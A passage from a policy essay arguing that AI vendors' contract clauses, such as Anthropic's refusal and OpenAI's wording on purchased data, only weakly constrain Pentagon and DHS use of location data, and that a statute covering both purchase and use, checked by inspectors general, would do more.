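Replacing a company that refuses is also fairly easy. Three months after Anthropic refused, the Pentagon had eight other suppliers. If all of them had insisted on the same clause, the Pentagon would have had a harder choice, but an agency could still use open-weight models or products like Webloc.

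Contracts still have some value. OpenAI's wording on purchased data gives its staff something definite to object to, and it gives journalists and members of Congress a promise to ask about. It also covers how an agency uses data, which a ban on purchases might not. A law that prohibited only new purchases would still let agencies run better models on data they already hold, such as the location data that CBP kept.

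A statute could cover the use of data as well as its purchase, and would apply whichever company supplied the AI. Agencies could still violate it, as DHS agencies did when they failed to complete privacy assessments required by law. But an inspector general could find that violation because there was a law to check their conduct against. No outside auditor checks whether the Pentagon keeps its promises to OpenAI.
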